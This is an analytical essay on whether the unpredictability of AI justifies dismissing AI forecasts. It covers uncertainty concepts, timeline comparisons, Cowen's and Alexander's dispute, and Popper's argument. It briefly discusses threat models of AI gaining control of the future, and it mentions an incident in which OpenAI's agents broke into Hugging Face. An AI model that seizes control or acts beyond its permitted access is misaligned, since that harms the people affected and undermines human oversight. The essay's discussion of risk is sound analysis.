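# Does the unpredictability of AI's future justify dismissing forecasts about it?

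## What does it mean to say that AI's future cannot be predicted?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and how they will affect people. Research groups, survey panels, prediction markets and the heads of AI companies all publish such estimates. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some forecasters see a real chance of enormous change, or catastrophe, within a few years. A forecast here means any statement that some future outcomes are more likely than others. It can be a date, a range, a probability or a claim about what will follow if something else happens.

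A common reply to forecasts about AI is that nobody can predict what AI will do. People who say this often mean that the forecasts, especially the alarming ones, can be ignored. The reply is hard to assess as it stands, because people can be ignorant of the future in several ways and can make several kinds of statement about it.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. A champagne maker, for example, cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but knows from experience what share will, and can count the loss as an ordinary cost. For a modern example, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the yearly risk of death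 in the United States at about 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes.

Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for cases too unlike one another to count in this way, such as a manufacturer's decision to build a new kind of factory. In a 1937 article, John Maynard Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. He saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability in any of these cases. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

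A third term, deep uncertainty, comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it as a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. A water agency planning for a river fifty years ahead faces deep uncertainty because climate models predict different flows, nobody can settle how much to trust each model, and farmers and cities want different things from the water.

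Most of what people want to know about advanced AI falls under the second and third headings. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026) place AGI forecasts under deep uncertainty. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But they count growth in computing power, which follows from the economics of hardware, among the inputs with real predictive value.

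People have long disputed whether a one-off event can have a probability at all, and Keynes was among the doubters. Those who do give numbers usually mean them as credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Someone with a 30% credence that a war will happen finds it about as believable as drawing a red ball from an urn in which three out of ten balls are red. The 30% is that person's judgement, not a frequency found by counting similar wars.

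One reason to write a probability as a number is that words can mislead. Mellers and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took it to mean something better.

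A single probability estimate is hard to call right or wrong, but a long series of them can be well or badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance come true, and likewise for other probabilities. If one of those claims turns out false, it may be among the 30% expected to be false. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

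### One question, five kinds of forecast

One question about AI's future is when AI will take over AI research. It matters because systems that build their own successors could speed up much of what comes after. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI development, give the question a definite target, the "superhuman AI researcher". AI reaches it roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A forecaster can answer the question in at least five ways.

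A point prediction names one date. One of the group's extrapolations gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Point predictions are easy to remember, but they are impossible to check if the target is vague. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ended its 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the entry doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade it a year later. The AI company Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was also vague, though less so. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first works out what would count as success, then argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

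A range gives two dates and the forecaster's confidence that the event will happen between them. A forecaster might say, for example, that they are 80% sure it will happen between 2027 and 2036. The dates in Lifland and colleagues' update, which run from February 2027 to mid-2028, are central estimates from different methods. They are easily mistaken for a range, but the event could happen well outside them.

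A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that a claim will come true by a deadline. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. A date like this, with equal chances on either side, is a median. Most of the dates quoted as "AI timelines" are medians, but they are easy to misread as point predictions.

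A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else does. The AI Futures Project's current dates are conditional, since they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that presented 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) with hypothetical findings about AI's ability to do AI research. The respondents then forecast how fast progress would become and how it would affect society. Sarma and colleagues want more questions of this form, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about which actions would change that chance.

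A conditional forecast can mix the effect of an event with the conditions that brought it about. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of someone who asks whether the economy will decline if one party wins an election, but wants to know whether the victory would cause the decline. Similarly, governments would be most likely to impose an AI slowdown in a world where AI already looked dangerous, so a forecast conditional on a slowdown would reflect those conditions as well as the policy's effect.

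A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. The best-known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through events in detail produces specific hypotheses, which he thinks is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. The date in the title was never the team's shared expectation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode, or likeliest year, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Other members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

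Suppose that AI takes over AI research in March 2029. The point prediction of September 2027 would be wrong, but the range from 2027 to 2036 would be right. Kokotajlo's 50% forecast for "before 2029" would have missed by three months, which would count slightly against him, though it would take many similar misses to count for much. If governments had imposed a slowdown in 2027, the conditional forecast could not have been tested, because its condition would not have been met. The scenario would have the wrong dates but might still have the right order of events.

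Someone can therefore fail at the first task without failing at the rest. A point prediction requires picking one outcome from many, and even someone who knows the exact odds may be unable to pick correctly. A person who knows that a die is fair has the probabilities exactly right, but will name the next roll correctly only one time in six. Nobody knows the odds for AI in that way, so the example shows only that being unable to predict the outcome doesn't rule out knowing the odds.

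The other forms can also fail by their own standards. In August 2026, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from new METR data that the factor was about 1.7, and looked for what was wrong with their model. If METR's data are sound, the August forecast was a poor probability forecast.

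### How far apart the forecasts stand

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, using data from inside the company. It reported on 5 November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports these limits, and also that one of Anthropic's founders agreed AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to state by how much.

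The AI Futures Project had already been moving its dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The November update shortened them much more. All its authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They also say that they published in haste and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusions.

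*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives a very different median expert date for AGI, 2050. It draws on LEAP, the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Panelists were asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that will happen if it does. The 2050 date answers the second question, so anyone who allows some chance of no AGI this century must put the unconditional median later. The experts still expect AI to have a major impact. Among those who answered both the first and latest waves of the survey, the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely description of AI's impact rose from 38% to 53%.

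Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, fall between the two. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, is older but useful here because its respondents forecast two different targets.

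| Who | When | Target | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | around the end of 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus users, from TechBullion | early 2026 | AGI on the site's own definition | 2033 |
| AI researchers, from Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
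| AI researchers, from Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | full automation of labour | 2116 |

Some of this spread comes from differences in definition. The two rows for AI researchers come from one survey but are 69 years apart, because full automation of labour requires businesses to deploy the machines as well as engineers to build them. Sarma and colleagues add that different framings of the same definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, criticises Metaculus's AGI test as too strict in one respect, since it includes robotics, and too lax in another, since a system could pass it without being able to do most remote jobs.

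Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel. According to Lee, the panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The AI Futures Project's target is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Its test is harder, apart from the panel's cost limit and requirement of majority agreement, yet its date is earlier. The panel answered six months before METR's report, but Kokotajlo's dates were already about two decades earlier than the panel's at the time. Most of that gap looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which fits Sarma and colleagues' finding that definitions explain some of the disagreement among forecasters but leave a substantial part unexplained.

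Forecasts also depend on who makes them and when. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus definition gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2048, but that was before ChatGPT was released. Most forecasters have since moved towards earlier dates. Even so, Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that almost everyone expected slower progress over the past 18 months than occurred.

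### Three conclusions from "nobody can predict this"

Median forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, so a person may well say that nobody can predict AI's future. That statement can express at least three conclusions, which differ in strength and in kind.

(a) *Exact forecasts deserve little confidence.* Someone who accepts this gives little weight to a date like "September 2027" but can still think AI is more likely to take over AI research in the next fifteen years than in the fifteen after that.

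(b) *No estimate is better than any other.* On this view, the AI Futures Project's dates, the expert panel's 2050 and a year picked at random are equally credible. Neither METR's figures from Anthropic nor any later evidence could make one more credible than another.

(c) *The possibility can be ignored.* This is a conclusion about how to act. A government or company that accepts it plans as though the event will not happen and spends nothing on preparing for it.

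The remaining sections cover which of the three, if any, follows from AI's unpredictability, starting with the economist Tyler Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty.

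## Does not knowing what will happen make any outcome less likely?

Cowen (2023) made his argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, on 27 March 2023. He expected AI to upset most people's lives, much as the printing press did when it helped bring about the scientific revolution and, on his account, the wars of religion. But he thought nobody could foresee AI's medium-term or long-term effects, just as nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had any real idea what changes would follow.

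He concludes that we should adopt "radical agnosticism" and consider every specific scenario unlikely. He calls human extinction through AI a "distant possibility", but says the same of every other future anyone might imagine, and thinks its place among them "simply should not impress you very much". He advises us to "take the plunge".

Cowen has other reasons for that advice besides agnosticism. He expects the long period of American dominance and slow technological change to end whatever anyone does about AI, so he doesn't think we can keep things as they are. He thinks AI could bring immense benefits and help with other dangers, and that if America waits, China may develop advanced AI first. He also favours alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

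Several of these supporting claims are themselves forecasts. Cowen writes that the good from AI "will considerably outweigh the bad", but later in the same post he says that nobody is good at predicting the long-term effects of a radical technology. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, then Cowen can't foresee that it will do more good than harm.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He thought humanity would probably survive, putting the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he says the inference would be bad even if AI turned out to be harmless.

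Cowen never wrote that everything would be fine, so Alexander had to guess at the missing step in Cowen's argument. One guess is that Cowen relies on a low base rate, meaning that the outcome has rarely or never occurred in similar cases. Hardly anything has ever come close to killing everyone, so only a strong argument could make extinction likely, and nobody has a strong argument in such an uncertain situation. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what would happen, yet few people would conclude that the ship was safe. There is no base rate for alien starships, and he thinks there is none for AI more intelligent than people.

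Cowen may instead be counting possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or the ship might be empty. If someone lists a hundred such possibilities and only one of them is that the aliens kill everyone, the danger seems to be 1%. If they extend the list past two hundred with other outcomes, the danger seems to fall below 0.5%.

Alexander's last guess is that Cowen treats a danger nobody can prove as if it had no chance of happening. He finds it hard to tell, because Cowen calls the danger a "distant possibility" without giving a number. That could mean 33%, 1%, or the 5–10% that Alexander takes to be the typical AI researcher's estimate.

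Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also disputed Cowen's history, arguing that someone who saw the first fires could have predicted that people would harness more and more of nature and come to dominate the Earth. That prediction would have been vague but right about what mattered most. Mowshowitz makes a similarly broad prediction about AI. If people build something more intelligent and much faster than themselves, which can be copied and set to pursue goals, he expects it to gain control of the future unless something prevents that, though he doesn't claim to know how it would happen.

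If he is right about this, the fact that each specific scenario is unlikely doesn't help Cowen's argument much. A prediction of the exact date, place and cause of a person's death is almost certain to be wrong, but the person will still die. Likewise, if there were 200 mutually exclusive ways for AI to cause extinction, each with a 0.1% chance, the total chance would be 20%. To show that extinction is unlikely, Cowen would need a reason to think that the total is small.

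### Why counting scenarios fails

The 1% for the alien ship comes from what philosophers call the principle of indifference. Under this principle, someone with no reason to think any of *n* possibilities more likely than the others should give each a credence of 1/*n*. The principle works well for dice, but people give the faces of a die equal chances because they know the faces are alike in shape and weight and have watched a great many dice fall.

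Without that kind of knowledge, the answer depends on how someone draws up the list. Take a person who knows nothing at all about whether AI will cause human extinction:

| How the person divides the outcomes | Credence in extinction |
|---|---|
| Extinction; survival | 1/2 |
| Extinction; survival in a worse world; survival in a better one | 1/3 |
| Extinction; 99 kinds of survival | 1/100 |
| 99 kinds of extinction; survival | 99/100 |

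The person knows equally little in every row. An optimist could write the third list and a pessimist the fourth without either of them having learned anything about AI.

It is difficult to repair the rule by requiring all the entries to be equally specific. Alexander shows why with a scenario in which the aliens' religion obliges them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. That plainly should count for less than "the aliens want to study us". But deciding how much less requires judging how likely each of them is, and the list was supposed to supply that judgement.

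The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose that an AI research project will take between one and four years and nobody knows more than that. If every length of time is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than two years is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or one third. But nobody knows any more about the speed of the work, which must lie between a quarter of the project per year and the whole of it. To finish in less than two years, the team must complete more than half the project per year. If every speed is equally likely, the chance of that is (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/4), or two thirds.

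This is a problem for Alexander too. He writes that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, and his example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" Suppose someone also asks whether bloxors are frimmic and whether they are dulbic, and a bloxor can be only one of the three. At 50% each, the chances add up to 150%. Keynes made the same objection in 1921, arguing that a book of unknown colour can't have a 50% chance each of being red, black and blue.

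Alexander could reply that anyone who knows the three are mutually exclusive is no longer totally ignorant. That may save the rule for nonsense words, but the rule then wouldn't apply to AI, since everybody knows something about what extinction and survival would involve. He also claims that anyone whose estimate differs from 50% needs to give a specific case for it. He is right, but an estimate of 50% needs one too. He says his own estimate of 33% rests on having thought about the question a lot.

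### When missing evidence counts

An argument from ignorance treats a claim as false because nobody has proved it true. Alexander's example is the early response to the coronavirus. On his account, doctors searched the literature, found no study of whether the virus could spread between people because nobody had done one, and told the public that there was no evidence it could.

Missing evidence does make an outcome less likely if someone has looked where the evidence would probably have turned up. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a building has a gas leak. They have a detector that catches nine leaks out of ten and never gives false alarms. If the detector is on and stays silent, the chance of a leak falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, but if it was switched off, the chance is still 50%.

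The fact that AI has not killed everyone so far is little evidence that it won't, because people who worry about extinction mostly worry about systems more capable than any that exist. They too would have expected to be alive today. Evidence about how current systems behave is more informative, but it can go out of date. In an interview from before the release of GPT-4, excerpted in *Tyler Cowen* on the Stanford blog the Book Haven, Cowen said of the idea that AI would destroy the world, "I just don't see the evidence." His reasons included that AI was a predictive language model and didn't interact with the physical world in a way that would let it do such a thing. That is an argument for a low probability, but it depended on what AI systems could do in early 2023.

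In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the writer Freddie deBoer comes closer to the argument from ignorance. He will take extreme claims about AI seriously only when someone can show him the effects now, and his motto is "prove, don't predict". Yet his post offers a bet on what AI will do over three years, and he considers it properly sceptical to say that today's predictions are "very unlikely to come true", which is also a forecast. He offers some support for that forecast by citing the wild predictions that eminent scientists once made about the Human Genome Project.

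### Which past cases should AI be compared with?

deBoer is using a reference class, a set of past cases to which someone compares a new one. Opponents in this dispute choose different classes and get very different answers. Alexander sets two of them against each other. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution, and each time, he says, the newcomer wiped out its predecessor, which suggests about 100%. He doesn't endorse the second figure. His point is that anyone who relies on one class has to say why it is better than the other, and that Cowen hadn't.

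A third class consists of past predictions of doom. *On AI Doom* finds that scientifically serious fears of human extinction began only with nuclear weapons. These few cases can't show much about whether such fears are usually mistaken. According to the essay, people today could reasonably disregard the latest warnings if every generation had expected the end of the world and had good arguments for it.

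The most important way to judge between reference classes is to check whether their past cases share the features that would cause the outcome. The plough and the printing press had no way of killing everyone, so the fact that they didn't is little evidence about an invention that might have one. A class limited to inventions that could conceivably kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, is more relevant but much smaller.

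If each of a hundred inventions had carried a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99^100, or about 37%, so our survival is compatible with a risk of that size. It is hard to reconcile with a 5% risk per invention, since the chance of surviving all hundred would then have been under 1%. Even this somewhat overstates the evidence against a high risk, because nobody would be around to count an invention that had killed everyone.

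Successor species do involve what worries people, a more capable rival, but the record doesn't clearly support "about 100%". Fossils indicate that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* coexisted in East Africa for perhaps half a million years. In other cases the older species may have evolved into the newer one. None of the earlier species designed or trained its successor, or could switch it off.

AI has something in common with both classes. Companies design and sell it, as they do other inventions, but it can also take actions that its makers didn't choose. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, the podcast host Liron Shapira discussed in 2026 a break-in by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because printing presses can't do anything similar, the incident is a reason to give the class of ordinary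 inventions less weight, though it doesn't come close to showing that AI could wipe out humanity.

A forecaster can use more than one reference class. Suppose someone thinks AI is 90% likely to behave like an ordinary invention, with an extinction risk of 0.1%, and 10% likely to behave like a rival species, with a risk of 50%. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. If they lower the chance of a rival species to 1%, the combined risk falls to about 0.6%. Most of the risk in both cases comes from the rival-species comparison, so two people who agree that AI will *probably* be like other inventions can still reach very different estimates. They would do better to argue about how likely AI is to become a rival than about how many inventions there have been. Some critics argue that the choice of class makes any such probability arbitrary, an objection that applies to the whole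 practice and not just to Cowen or Alexander.

### The strongest version of Cowen's case

Cowen is more persuasive about how people reason than about AI itself. He complains about people who argue themselves into believing that AI is an existential risk, for instance with a nine-part argument that uses eight new concepts. If an argument needs all nine steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 39% likely. At 80% per step, it is 13% likely. Someone who finds each step convincing may not notice how the doubts compound, and after enough time with the argument may feel that they have seen the future, which Cowen calls an "illusion of predictability".

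In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) similarly worries about long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts. He adds that selection effects influence which arguments people discover and pass on. If those who fear AI spend years developing arguments for the danger while those who don't fear it work on something else, most of the available arguments will point to danger whether or not it is real. Sempere still thinks the risk is important, but he objects to estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070.

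Multiplying the steps' probabilities only works when every step is necessary. If several routes lead to the same disaster, it can still happen when a step in one of them fails. A good outcome might also require a long chain of steps. Mowshowitz's argument has fewer steps than the one Cowen mocks, though a step such as "will gain control unless something prevents it" contains several assumptions.

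Cowen also thinks that disaster is easier to describe than adaptation, and that this makes people who try to imagine the future from scratch more pessimistic the longer they talk. This seems right about many past changes. About four in ten American workers were in farming in 1900, and about one in fifty were in 2000. Someone told in 1900 that nearly all those jobs would disappear could easily have pictured farmhands out of work, but not people working as web designers or airline crew.

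When Cowen says that one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to take over, he alludes to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. They can adjust to a change that none of them foresaw, in ways nobody could have predicted. An analyst who can't see how society would cope with AI therefore hasn't shown that it won't cope.

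This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of lasting mass unemployment or social collapse, but a weaker reason to doubt confident predictions of extinction. Decentralised societies adjust by trial and error, which works only if some people survive the errors. They also adjust because some members notice dangers early and warn the others, so forecasts of disaster can help them adjust.

Prakash Narayanan, who co-hosts the programme *AI in the AM*, does apply the argument to extinction. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with Shapira, he puts the risk by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that no single AI can take control of the future in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. This is a specific reason to expect survival, unlike an appeal to ignorance, but it would justify zero only if markets could not possibly fail to prevent such a takeover.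 Narayanan also expects AI to be improving itself within a year, and gives a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050.

At its strongest, Cowen's case supports distrust of detailed stories and of very high probabilities built on long arguments. It also gives some reason to lower estimates of the chance of disaster, because people are bad at imagining how others will adapt. It doesn't establish by how much, and someone who went from 30% to 10% would still have good reason to worry.

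### What Cowen has said since

Cowen has not kept to radical agnosticism. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) expected AI to cause a crisis about what it is to be a person, and thought it could bring unprecedented flourishing. According to Fortune (2026), Cowen told a conference in New York in May 2026 that "AI will not bring mass unemployment," though he expected it to change most jobs and the adjustment to be hard. He also argued there that human bottlenecks would hold AI's effect on economic growth to about half a percentage point a year. In a post that month, reproduced in *Tyler Cowen on Robert Wright’s The God Test* (2026), he wrote that he was "somewhat worried" about how AI would change people's sense of awe.

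He is also confident that AI will keep advancing. In August 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop it or slow it significantly, though he allowed that some AI companies might go bankrupt. In a column there that March, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", he argued that the government shouldn't slow AI down because America's enemies wouldn't slow theirs.

These may be good forecasts, but several are about the medium-term effects of a radical technology, and in 2023 he said nobody was good at predicting those. He now seems to think some such predictions are possible. If so, he can't dismiss predictions of catastrophe merely because they are predictions, and has to say what is wrong with them.

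Cowen has tried to do so with an argument about markets. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he asks why people who fear AI don't buy put options, which pay out if share prices fall. They could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on options that pay out only after a very large fall, and keep the rest of their money in shares. In many of the bad scenarios, the options would pay out during a period of alarm before the end. Since few worriers buy them, he suspects that deep down they feel "it really won't be that bad after all".

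The post is a reply to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone. On that view, a bet against the market would probably lose money, and in the worst case nobody would be alive to spend the winnings. The columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety gave him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off. If investors were slow to become alarmed, the options would also expire worthless year after year, and share prices might rise even as AI became more dangerous.

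Cowen's argument from interest rates may be stronger, and Shapira, who fears extinction from AI, concedes him a point here. People who expect to be dead soon, or much richer, have less reason to save, so if many people strongly held such beliefs, long-term interest rates should rise. But interest rates are evidence only of what investors believe. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, as Cowen argued in 2023, investors can't either, so their calm is no reason for reassurance.

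### "It cannot be ruled out" does not mean "likely"

People who fear AI can make the opposite mistake and treat uncertainty as evidence of danger. "There's no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity," according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). That doesn't imply that the danger is considerable, because a possibility that nobody can rule out may have a chance of one in two or one in a billion. The alien ship example shows that ignorance is no reason to feel safe, but it gives no reason to think that the aliens are hostile, and much of the alarm it produces probably comes from films.

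Mowshowitz makes a version of this mistake in one part of his reply. He suggests that a truly agnostic person should consider all the possible arrangements of matter, or all the possible minds and their values, and notice that most of them contain little that people would care about. This applies the principle of indifference to a different list of possibilities. But developers train an AI on human writing, test it, and sell it to customers who want it to be useful, so it isn't a random pick from all possible minds. They may still fail to control it, but that depends on how well the training and testing work, which we can't learn by counting possible minds. His argument that more capable things tend to take control from less capable ones doesn't depend on this counting.

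Radical agnosticism, applied evenly, should make everyone less sure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, would have to lower his estimate of that risk, and Narayanan would have to raise his from zero. Neither would have to move to the middle, because each has arguments for his view, and agnosticism is only one reply to them.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, by a philosopher, makes a more careful case for concern, starting from a smaller claim. It asks whether those who dismiss the danger think it negligible, or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. Its own argument assumes that humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, since nothing in principle prevents it, and then asks the reader to allow at least a 1% chance of this within five years. Companies are not putting the same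 effort into superintelligence in every decade, so a critic can't conclude that the chance for any one decade must be tiny just because there are a great many decades in which it might happen. The 1% is a modest demand in 2026. However, it is only the chance that superintelligence arrives, and the premise doesn't address how likely superintelligence would then be to kill everyone.

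## Does the growth of knowledge make AI unpredictable in principle?

Karl Popper, to whom Cowen alluded, made a stronger claim than Cowen did. He thought he had shown that nobody could predict the future course of history, no matter how clever they were or how good their data was, because history depends on what people will discover. AI progress also depends on discoveries, so his argument seems to apply to it directly.

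### Popper's argument

Popper grew up in Vienna and was briefly a Marxist in his teens. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his name for the belief that social science can and should predict humanity's future by finding the laws or trends behind history. A leading example was Marx's claim that capitalism must give way to socialism. *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that by 1935 Popper already thought historicism a fruitless method, but only later believed that he could refute it. His refutation has five steps:

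1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no science of history that forecasts as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus couldn't allow for what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Marx had a further problem, because his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and change their practices to avoid a revolution. A forecast of AI catastrophe could likewise defeat itself if it led governments to take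 precautions that worked.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that knowledge wouldn't have been a later discovery. Popper accepted that this falls short of a proof, but he gave one in *The Open Universe* (1982) and credited the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing.

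In outline, the proof is about a computer that has to predict its own state at noon from all the relevant laws and a full description of its present state. To get the answer, it must work through everything it will do before noon, including making this prediction. It can't work through those steps faster than it carries them out, so it finishes at noon at the earliest, which is too late for a prediction. A second computer could try to predict the first, but the two together form a larger predictor that can't predict itself. Popper treated a society of scientists as a predictor of this kind and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

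Popper also said that his argument rules out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may affect the outcome. Economists, he said, can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can make unconditional prophecies about eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but human societies aren't like that.

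The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on no deliberate slowdown, but they also depend on the growth of knowledge, because they depend on how fast researchers or AI systems will find improvements. A forecaster could make that rate a condition too, and predict only what will happen if improvements continue at a certain rate. That would satisfy Popper, but anyone using the forecast would have to judge how likely the condition was to hold.

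### How much does the proof rule out?

The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed Popper's *The Open Universe* for the *London Review of Books*. He thought it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future *with certainty*. That is much weaker than saying it can predict nothing about its future. The computer in the proof can't work out in advance its complete state at noon, but it may be able to predict that it will still be running, or that its memory will be about half full.

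Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short version of the argument doesn't show there will be any future knowledge. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then by definition nobody has any of it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his students they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

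This objection doesn't affect the proof about the computer, which doesn't depend on how anyone defines future knowledge, but it shows that Popper needs a fact about the world as well as logic. We expect discoveries to keep surprising us because they have in the past. That is a good reason, and the article accepts it, but it is an extrapolation, so a Popperian who relies on it can't object to extrapolation as such.

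The article adds that people might foresee some important developments in history even if they can't foresee them all. A Popperian could reply that any new discovery might upset any prediction, but some predictions are much easier to upset than others. For example, nobody knows what scientists will discover in the next ten years, but hardly anyone doubts that people will still be eating then.

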